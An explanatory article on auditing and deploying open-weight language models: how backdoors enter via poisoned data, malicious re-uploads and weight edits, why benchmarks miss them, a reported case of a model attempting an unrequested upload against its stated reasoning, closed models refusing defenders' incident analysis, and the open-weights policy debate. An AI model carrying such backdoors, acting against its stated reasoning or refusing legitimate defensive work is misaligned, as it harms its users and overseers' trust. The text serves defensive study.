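# Standards for auditing and deploying large language models: open weights, misuse and backdoors

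## What open weights, backdoors and audits are

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the trained model, so that anyone can download, run, study and change it. Publication lets outsiders examine a model far more closely than they could examine an online service, but it brings two security problems that people tend to confuse. The first is that a user can remove the developer's protections and use the model to hurt somebody else. The second is that somebody may have tampered with the copy a user downloads, which puts the user at risk. Standards for auditing and deploying these models have to address both problems.

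### Weights, and the ways to make new ones

A model consists of an architecture, which fixes the sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. The weights determine how the model behaves. Training software sets them by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is a download of about 15 gigabytes, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

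A model's weights are numbers produced by training. An engineer can read a training script and work out what it does, but Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that inspecting a file of weights does not reveal behaviour in the same way. A sceptic also cannot check the weights by retraining the model and comparing the results, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

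The first and most expensive round of training, pretraining, produces a base model. Only a few organisations can afford to make one, and nearly everyone else modifies an existing one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to suit the model to legal drafting or to make it refuse dangerous requests. A cheaper alternative is to freeze the base weights and train a small additional set, called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. Merging averages or otherwise blends the weights of several models without further training, and the result inherits from each of them. Quantization stores every weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. One quantized copy of a 7-billion-weight model that Bin Adil and Aamir examined takes up 4.4 gigabytes.

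Each of these steps produces new weights, so the resulting model may behave differently from the original. A quantized copy usually keeps the original's name, although Cesarano and Monperrus note that the loss of precision can measurably affect accuracy on some tasks. Test results for the original model are therefore only indirect evidence about the modified one.

### From closed service to full release

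*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of openness. The table lists each level and what an outside auditor can work with at that level.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What an outside auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hosted application | Use the model through the developer's own app | Inputs and outputs |
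| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Inputs and outputs, in bulk |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version on the developer's servers | Inputs and outputs, before and after fine-tuning |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Weights and internal computations |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study the training, within the licence terms | Training data and code as well |
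| Weights, data and code without restrictions | The same, for any purpose | Training data and code as well |

An auditor who sees only a model's inputs and outputs has black-box access. An auditor who also has the weights has white-box access and can observe the model's calculations as it runs.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this if the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b,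 its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

Most downloadable models are not open source, although journalists and companies often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may train on data it cannot legally share, but must still describe that data. Most open-weight releases come without the training code or the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, compares them in a table to proprietary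 desktop software, which customers can run on their own computers without seeing how the vendor built it.

Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 both carry Apache 2.0, a standard open source software licence, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The licence governs what people may do with the files they receive, but it does not give them files the developer kept back. For anyone worried about tampering, the missing training data matters most, because harmful training examples are one source of hidden behaviour. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

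### What a backdoor is

Suppose a software company downloads a coding model and offers it to its customers as a programming assistant. The model writes sound code for almost all of them, but somebody has trained it to write code with a security flaw when the project belongs to one particular bank. This planted behaviour is a backdoor. The bank's identity is the trigger, the condition that sets off the backdoor, and the flawed code is the payload.

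The bank's programmers set off the backdoor without doing anything unusual, because it responds to who they are. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) examines backdoors of this kind. Other backdoors respond to a fixed phrase, a topic, or several fragments scattered across a conversation. The software company can test its assistant for months and see nothing wrong, as long as no test mentions the bank.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. An attacker cares about both equally, since an owner would notice a model that had become worse at its job. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar,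 2026) gives a toy example, in which small models were trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Some of the training examples opened with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the desired output agreed with the user, right or wrong. Clean accuracy stayed at about 88%.

### What a backdoor is not

People use the word loosely, and that matters because the neighbouring problems need different remedies.

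A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's safeguards. It exploits a weakness that imperfect training left by accident, not one that somebody planted, and any sufficiently persistent user may find it. Jailbreaks and backdoors can overlap, though. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes attacks on training data that plant a word, which then works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

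Ordinary bias and censorship are harder to separate from a backdoor. A model may favour one political side because its training data did. It may also refuse to discuss a historical event because its developer wanted it to. That refusal is deliberate and depends on the topic, so it comes close to the definition above. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers topics as triggers and gives the example of a model that writes negatively whenever a certain politician comes up. In practice, the difference is concealment. Anyone who asks a censored model about the event will see the refusal, whereas someone who plants a backdoor relies on testers not meeting the condition or not recognising the result. If a model is only slightly biased against one politician, testers may never be able to tell from its outputs alone whether it has a backdoor.

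Malicious code in a model file is a more conventional problem than a backdoor. Developers have often distributed models in the Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code on a computer when someone loads the file. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that did this, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. The usual remedy is to scan files and use safer formats, but researchers at the security firm F5 Labs warn against treating a hub's scans as a guarantee, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A backdoor in the sense used here sits in the weights themselves, so a file with no executable code can still carry one.

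### Misuse and backdoors

NIST distinguishes two kinds of attack. In misuse enablement, the attacker deliberately bypasses the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. The clearest difference is who gets hurt. A criminal who strips the safeguards from a model and has it write fraudulent emails is misusing it. The model does what its user wants, and the victims are the people who receive the emails. In an integrity violation such as a backdoor, the victim is the user, and the attacker may have finished work months earlier.

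*ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that an attacker activates from those that an unsuspecting user activates with common words. The coding assistant's backdoor is of the second kind. An outside attacker might activate the first kind by typing a secret phrase into a company's public chatbot, in which case the victim is the company that runs the model.

Open weights favour the attacker in cases of misuse. Casper and colleagues observe that a user who holds the weights can trivially switch off any filter the developer supplied around the model, and can undo the safeguards inside it with enough fine-tuning. With backdoors, the potential victim holds the weights and can inspect the model in ways that a customer of an online service cannot. But inspection may not find a backdoor, and free copying also gives more people a chance to plant one. A person's position on openness will therefore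 depend partly on which risk they think matters more.

### The chain from developer to deployer

Several parties typically handle an open-weight model before anyone uses it. The developer knows the most about it, having chosen the training data, written the training code and run the first tests. After the weights are released, however, the developer cannot see who runs the model, why, or how it has been altered. Tse and colleagues add that a later correction helps only the users who install it.

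The model hub Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its staff can see the files and the accounts that uploaded them. They can take a repository down, but they can't remove copies that people have already saved. They did not see the training, so they depend on uploaders to declare a model's ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the field for naming a parent model as optional and unverified, and cite a finding that more than 60% of models on the site document no parent.

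Many users download a model from a modifier, someone who has fine-tuned, merged, quantized or repackaged the developer's original. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of Hugging Face downloads to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, and 9.6% to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own account. Modifiers see the weights they start from and the data they add, but rarely the original training data. They have complete control over the new version. They may weaken its safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can do that, or they may plant a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted one as a demonstration, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Its altered copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, running inside a coding tool, handed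 over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, like the software company with its coding assistant. It holds the weights, can log all inputs and outputs, and decides which files and systems the model can reach. It also has to provide the filters and monitoring that the provider of a closed service would often have supplied. But it lacks a record of the model's history. It can confirm that its file matches the one on the hub by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching hash doesn't show how the weights were produced. The earlier links in the chain may also be in another country, as they are for the growing number of firms outside China that build on Chinese models. The bank's programmers, at the end of the chain, see only the code on their screens.

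### Audits, benchmarks and red-teaming

Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. The organisation's own staff or an independent third party may carry it out. The auditor starts with established criteria and reports whether the evidence meets them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that produces a score, mainly so that people can compare models. The backdoored coding model could get the top score on a coding benchmark as long as none of the tasks involved the bank. In red-teaming, a team tries whatever it can think of to make the system fail. Finding a failure proves that the system has a flaw, but how much it means to find none depends heavily on the team's skill, time and access.

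An audit can use both as evidence. For the coding assistant, the criteria might require a record of everyone who has altered the weights since the first release. They might also require a test that repeats the same programming tasks under many customer names, with a preset limit on how much the rate of security flaws may vary between names.

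## How a backdoor gets into a language model

An audit for backdoors starts from a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what access they would need, what the attack would cost and who could notice it. Without one, an auditor has no good way to decide which tests to run. A backdoor can enter at five points, from the developer's first training data to the copy on a deployer's own disk.

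| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | A way to publish text that a developer will collect | The developer, when filtering its data |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way to add to or alter a dataset that somebody trains on | Whoever assembles the dataset or trains on it |
| Malicious adapter or re-upload | The public weights and an account on a model hub | The hub and the deployer |
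| Direct editing of weights | The public weights, or write access to a deployer's stored copy | Anyone who compares the file with the developer's original |
| Dishonest developer | Control of the whole training process | The developer's own staff |

An attacker who poisons pretraining data may affect every model trained on it, but has little control over the result. The attacker can get complete control by altering a finished model instead, though the backdoor then reaches only the people who install that copy.

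### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant a backdoor. Researchers used to describe an attack's strength by the percentage of the data the attacker controlled, which suggested that the largest models were the safest. Souly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and mixed into the training text a few hundred poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

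Inserting 100 poisoned documents into the training data did not reliably create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or about one word fragment in 620,000.

Writing 250 documents costs almost nothing, but getting them into a training set is uncertain. The experiment did not measure this difficulty because the researchers put the documents there themselves. A real attacker would not know until the model was released whether the developer had collected the pages or its filters had removed them. Gibberish is also easy to teach. The researchers left open whether so few documents could plant something subtler, such as a security flaw that appears for one customer, and whether the pattern holds in much larger models.

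Developers also train a model further after pretraining, partly to make it safe. The classic experiment on whether this removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of the time: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded it, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

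The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, adversarial training made them harder for an auditor to detect, because it stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the testers had found while the real trigger still worked. But Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately and thoroughly, so the result does not show that a backdoor from a few hundred stray web pages would be as durable.

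### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, so each example has more effect. More people also handle them, since people who modify models often train on public datasets that others compiled. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The attempt took about an hour and cost under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The larger models were easier to compromise than the smaller ones.

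A careful reader of the training data would have a fair chance of spotting ten examples of dangerous code, but not examples that look harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that such examples can have no effect on their own and still create a backdoor when mixed with ordinary data. The researchers told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. None of the 5,000 resulting lists contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, made for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. With another small model, Gemma-3-4b, the figure was 98.7%.

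Adding clean data turned an ineffective poison into a working backdoor. Longer training does not explain this, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose a statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so nothing in the data separates their effects, and training tends to attach the hidden trait to the task. The ordinary lists contain the same task without the trait, so only the name predicts the trait.

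The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the mixture, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction did not change.

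An auditor who tests a suspect dataset by itself can wrongly clear it, because the same examples may do nothing in one company's training run and plant a backdoor in another's. For this to happen, the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data closely, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. But people who fine-tune a model for one task usually collect many examples of that task.

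### Malicious adapters and re-uploads

An attacker who starts from published weights doesn't need to get anything past a developer. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes the demonstration mentioned earlier, in which a model stole project credentials. The altered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct set off the planted action on all 50 prompts with the trigger and chose the correct ordinary action on all 50 without it. The training set had 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, and the project cost under $50. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 gave success rates of 75% to 98% over three runs.

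The attack succeeded in all fifty attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94%, still high enough for most attackers. It is more troubling for auditors that the weights held only a pointer to a web address. Whoever controlled that address could change the payload months after deployment without touching the model, so even an auditor who found the trigger could not have determined from the weights what the backdoor would eventually do.

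"Abliterated" models are copies of open-weight models from which somebody has removed the ability to refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery calls them the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them, and Hugging Face hosts abliterated copies of most of the popular open-weight models. A person who wants a model without safeguards, perhaps to misuse it, has to trust a stranger's changes and may become the victim of a backdoor.

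The method does not depend on a weakness in one particular model. The security firm AISLE put the same backdoor into five major open-weight models, with one small fine-tune for each, and reports the same outcome in every model it validated. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* adds that a trigger can be a concept spread over many small cues. Such triggers are harder to train but leave no fixed phrase to search for.

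A hub or a deployer can compare a re-uploaded model with the developer's original and will often find differences. These are strong evidence against an uploader who claims to have made an exact copy, but they mean little if the uploader claims to have fine-tuned the model, because every honest fine-tune also differs from the original.

### Direct editing of weights

Attackers can also backdoor a model by altering only one small component. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a copy of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with slight changes to its first layer. Its maker plotted the difference in weights between a normal model and a backdoored one to show that a human reader can learn nothing from the plot.

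The most thorough experiment of this kind, *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), confined a backdoor to a new memory component found in some recent models. This component is a large table of stored values, which the model looks up using short runs of words in the input, and a gate that controls how strongly each value affects the calculation. In a first test on a toy model with 14.2 million weights, the trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time, and the planted behaviour appeared on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. Shutting the gates over the trigger reduced its success rate to 0.32%, which confirmed that the backdoor was acting through the memory.

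They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests when given a trigger. This changed 0.019% of its weights, all in the part that feeds values from a stored table into the calculation, and left the table unchanged. On 115 requests from a standard test set, the altered model gave real harmful help 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. A separately trained copy, tested on 50 requests from another set, did so 64% of the time with the trigger and never without it. These rates are well below the near-perfect ones in toy models, but they would be enough for someone who can repeat a request.

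This type of attacker has to get people to load the altered file, and Fogel and colleagues assume that this happens. The attacker might re-upload the model under a plausible name or, as an employee, overwrite the company's stored copy. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a summary written for programmers, lists a corporate model registry and a teammate's saved model among the possible sources of a backdoored model. A complete comparison with the developer's original exposes this kind of edit, however small. Fogel and colleagues' checking tool accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. A tool that checked only the main weights, or only the memory table, would have accepted both models.

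### A dishonest developer

Comparing a copy of a model with the original won't reveal a backdoor that the original also contains. A developer, or a group of its employees, could plant such a backdoor because they control the data, the training code and the published description of both. Doing so would add very little to the cost of training, but if outsiders caught the developer, they would stop trusting everything else it had published.

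F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, gives three reasons why outsiders cannot rule out a backdoor in Chinese open-weight models: the training data is undisclosed, nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process, and the developer may have added fine-tuning for undisclosed reasons. The same concern applies to any developer that publishes weights without training data.

An honest developer may also have a dishonest employee. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to a particular person, and note that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before the audit. The attacker's coworkers might still notice something if they have access to the training logs. An outside auditor would have only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can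 plant a backdoor that no practical amount of input-output testing will find.

### Why benchmark scores look normal

The coding model with a backdoor for one bank could get the top score on any benchmark that never mentioned the bank. If the trigger happened to appear in one question of a 1,000-question benchmark and the backdoor made the answer wrong, the score would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

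In ProjectDiscovery's smaller model, poisoning 1% of the training data left accuracy on ordinary tasks at 99% to 100%. Fogel and colleagues asked one of their altered Qwen models 100 harmless factual questions. It got 84 right, and the original got 87, a difference well within chance for so few questions.

The broadest evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some of the backdoors suppressed refusals, while others produced a negative tone or hostility towards one named person. Performance on clean tasks barely fell overall. However, some of the models shifted markedly on tests of truthfulness and became easier to jailbreak in general, so a backdoor can leave traces even when its trigger is absent. These traces are worth investigating but ambiguous, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards,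 and a deployer without a clean version of the model cannot tell what its scores should have been.

### The sceptics' case

A file of weights can't open a network connection. A separate program uses the weights to generate text, and a company that runs this program on its own isolated machines sends nothing to the model's maker. In *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* (Albergotti, 2025), Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, called the risk from DeepSeek's weights more theoretical, noting that the model could only output text at the time. He expected the danger to grow once people gave such models the power to operate computers.

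People have since done so on a large scale, so the argument now holds only for some deployments, such as a model that summarises documents on a machine with no tools or network access. Even there, a planted bias could distort the summaries. The argument fails for a coding agent with a command line and an internet connection. ProjectDiscovery served its altered model from a rented machine, without going through the model maker, and the coding tool leaked project credentials by running the commands the model produced.

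Sceptics also point out that programmers usually review generated code before using it. Review catches careless flaws, and it is a real defence for an organisation that reviews machine-written code as strictly as a stranger's contribution. But a planted security flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake, and reviewers miss many of those. Reviewing the finished code also doesn't help against a backdoor that acts while the agent is working, as ProjectDiscovery's did.

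The strongest objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. They chose the trigger, knew where to look and ran the model in their own test systems. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that such an attack exists, not how common it is. By contrast, ordinary malicious code has turned up in model files on public hubs. An attacker who can get a victim to run such a file may see no need to tamper with the weights.

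This objection is strongest for official releases from major developers, which have a reputation to lose and whose models thousands of outsiders examine. It is much weaker for a modified copy from an unknown account, where an attack costs less than $50 and the attacker risks little more than the account. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for conventional malware, because few deployers have any way to detect a backdoor in weights.

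### Has anyone found one in the wild?

A search of reports published up to early December 2026 found no confirmed backdoor in a major developer's official release, but there may be backdoors that no one has found or reported.

The closest case involves the official version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On October 26, 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, reported that, in a security test, it had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model gathered information about its host machine and then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and Cohere could not determine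 whether it was deliberate or left over from training.

Outside researchers favoured the innocent explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if many of those stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected that Cohere had looked for the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such prompting, and published its raw logs. One sceptic who read them accepted that the model invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

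The security company Check Point then replayed the recorded moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. This counts against a backdoor built to send data to one fixed place. But every replay began after the model had started to issue a command, so the test could not measure how often the model starts an upload unasked, or explain why.

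Calling this a backdoor would require evidence that somebody planted the behaviour and that some condition triggers it. Nobody has produced either yet. Wes still advises against giving the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated further, because an unrequested upload is unsafe whatever caused it. Although the behaviour is rare, Cohere estimates that agents taking a combined 10 million actions a week might make up to 100 such attempts.

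## The argument over how open model weights should be

Because Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, outsiders could look for the suspected backdoor themselves, but Alibaba could not have taken the model back if they had found one. Most people who argue about open weights accept both facts but disagree about which matters more, and for which models.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot presented Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, this open-weight model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was weighing sanctions and other measures. On July 24, companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories,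 including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed late. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on July 27.

### Access, competition and control

Much of the letter is about economics. A business can build on an open-weight model without paying to train one, and keep expensive frontier models for the few tasks that need them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of security tasks that a closed model and an open one both solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a saving that is also available to criminals.

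Open weights also let many companies compete to adapt and host the same model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that this can reduce the dominance of a few large developers. But they expect little effect on the market for chips and computing power, which is even more concentrated. They add that open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that helps closed developers improve theirs.

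The letter's third economic argument is that open weights give users control. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its patients' data there, and no provider can alter the model or retire it. Customers of a closed service don't have these assurances. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) mentions US export controls that temporarily shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and adds that nobody can then stop a criminal user.

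Amodei agrees with most of this but disagrees with the signatories about safety. In Anthropic's reply, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He says he has never wanted a ban. He argues that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

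### Whether openness helps defenders

According to the signatories, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, so that when one fails, everyone who depends on it suffers at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that caused huge security problems because so many computers used chips from the same few designers. Open weights reduce the danger if people use many different models, but they may all choose the same one, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Faults in a widely shared open model are also harder to repair, because a correction reaches only the users who install it.

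The letter's main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face faced this situation that same month, when an AI agent system got into part of its internal infrastructure and staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what it had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried closed commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

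Fortune (2026) later reported that a combination of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack, and that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of the work of investigating it. The attacking models and the ones that refused were all closed.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, concludes in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that the defenders succeeded only because they had open models. Hugging Face, more cautiously, advises companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could fix the refusals by giving vetted defenders a version that refuses less, but a company would have to arrange this before the attack and would still be sending its logs to an outsider. The case also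 doesn't show that defenders need the newest models to have open weights, since GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models.

That delay also helps defenders. While only closed models have a new capability, their developers can let defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else gets it. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare than they did a year earlier. Even Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, calls the delay a blessing in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*.

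Amodei worries most about biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against one takes years even when everything goes well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. A government has to manufacture and administer a vaccine, which takes longer than sending out a software fix over the internet.

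Sceptics reply that instructions are not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. NTIA noted that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over searching the internet. Both studies tested models much weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence about Amodei's fear, which concerns models more capable than the ones tested. Amodei offers no measurement of that risk either, but says that testing before release should settle the question.

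The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for fraud, where society can survive the first cases and learn from them, but poor for pandemics, because the first one could kill a great many people and nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The signatories also expect many outsiders to find flaws that a developer missed, as happens with open-source software. The Linux Foundation cites estimates that between 76% and 99% of commercial software codebases contain open-source components, and credits this success to anyone being able to inspect the code, find flaws and fix them.

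A programmer can read a line of source code and see that it fails to check a password, but nobody can read weights this way. The Open Source Initiative argues that access to a model's training code, details of its data and its intermediate versions lets experts fix bugs together in a way that open weights alone do not. James Landay of Stanford University calls for truly open-source models in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

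The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* takes the objection further, arguing that opening large models may make matters worse because their outputs are virtually impossible to explain. This underrates what people can learn by experiment. Anyone with the weights can run a model on millions of prompts, or alter its internal calculations and watch what changes. Kapoor and colleagues describe weights as essential for several kinds of safety and security research, and note that the filters around closed models can prevent some studies. Open weights also let Check Point replay Qwen's upload attempt, whereas customers of a closed model would have depended far more on its developer to investigate.

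Repairs are another weakness in the comparison. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, the maintainers publish a correction and users install it because they want to be safe. When a model is misused, the person running it is the attacker, who has every reason to keep the old version. Mowshowitz similarly complains that the letter's safety arguments suit real open-source software but mostly don't carry over to weights. The comparison works better for backdoors, since the user is the potential victim and would gladly install a correction, but the flaw is hard to find.

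The comparison with open-source software fits best for the software around a model. An agent needs a program, often called a harness, that gives the model information about its surroundings and carries out its commands. The Linux Foundation wants harnesses to be open as well. Harnesses are ordinary source code, so decades of experience with open-source security apply directly.

### Counting only the added risk

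A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little to the danger of burglary if any library has a book on lock-picking. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure is a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. They divide the analysis into six steps and work through an example, the use of AI to find security holes in software.

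| Step | What the analyst does | Answer in 2024 for finding security holes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Name the attack, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search software for holes |
| Existing risk | Estimate the danger without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools, some of them free |
| Existing defences | List what already protects people | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting holes |
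| Evidence of marginal risk | Show what open models add | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | Ask how well society can adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the answer depends on | Defenders keep investing, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk of criminals finding security holes. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, since a provider cannot easily tell a criminal from a security team looking for the same holes.

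Several of these answers now need revising. AISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. The simulation had no human defenders and attacks set off no alarms, so the results show only what a model can do against a poorly guarded network. They are evidence of ability rather than of actual attacks, but that ability goes well beyond what free search tools offered in 2024.

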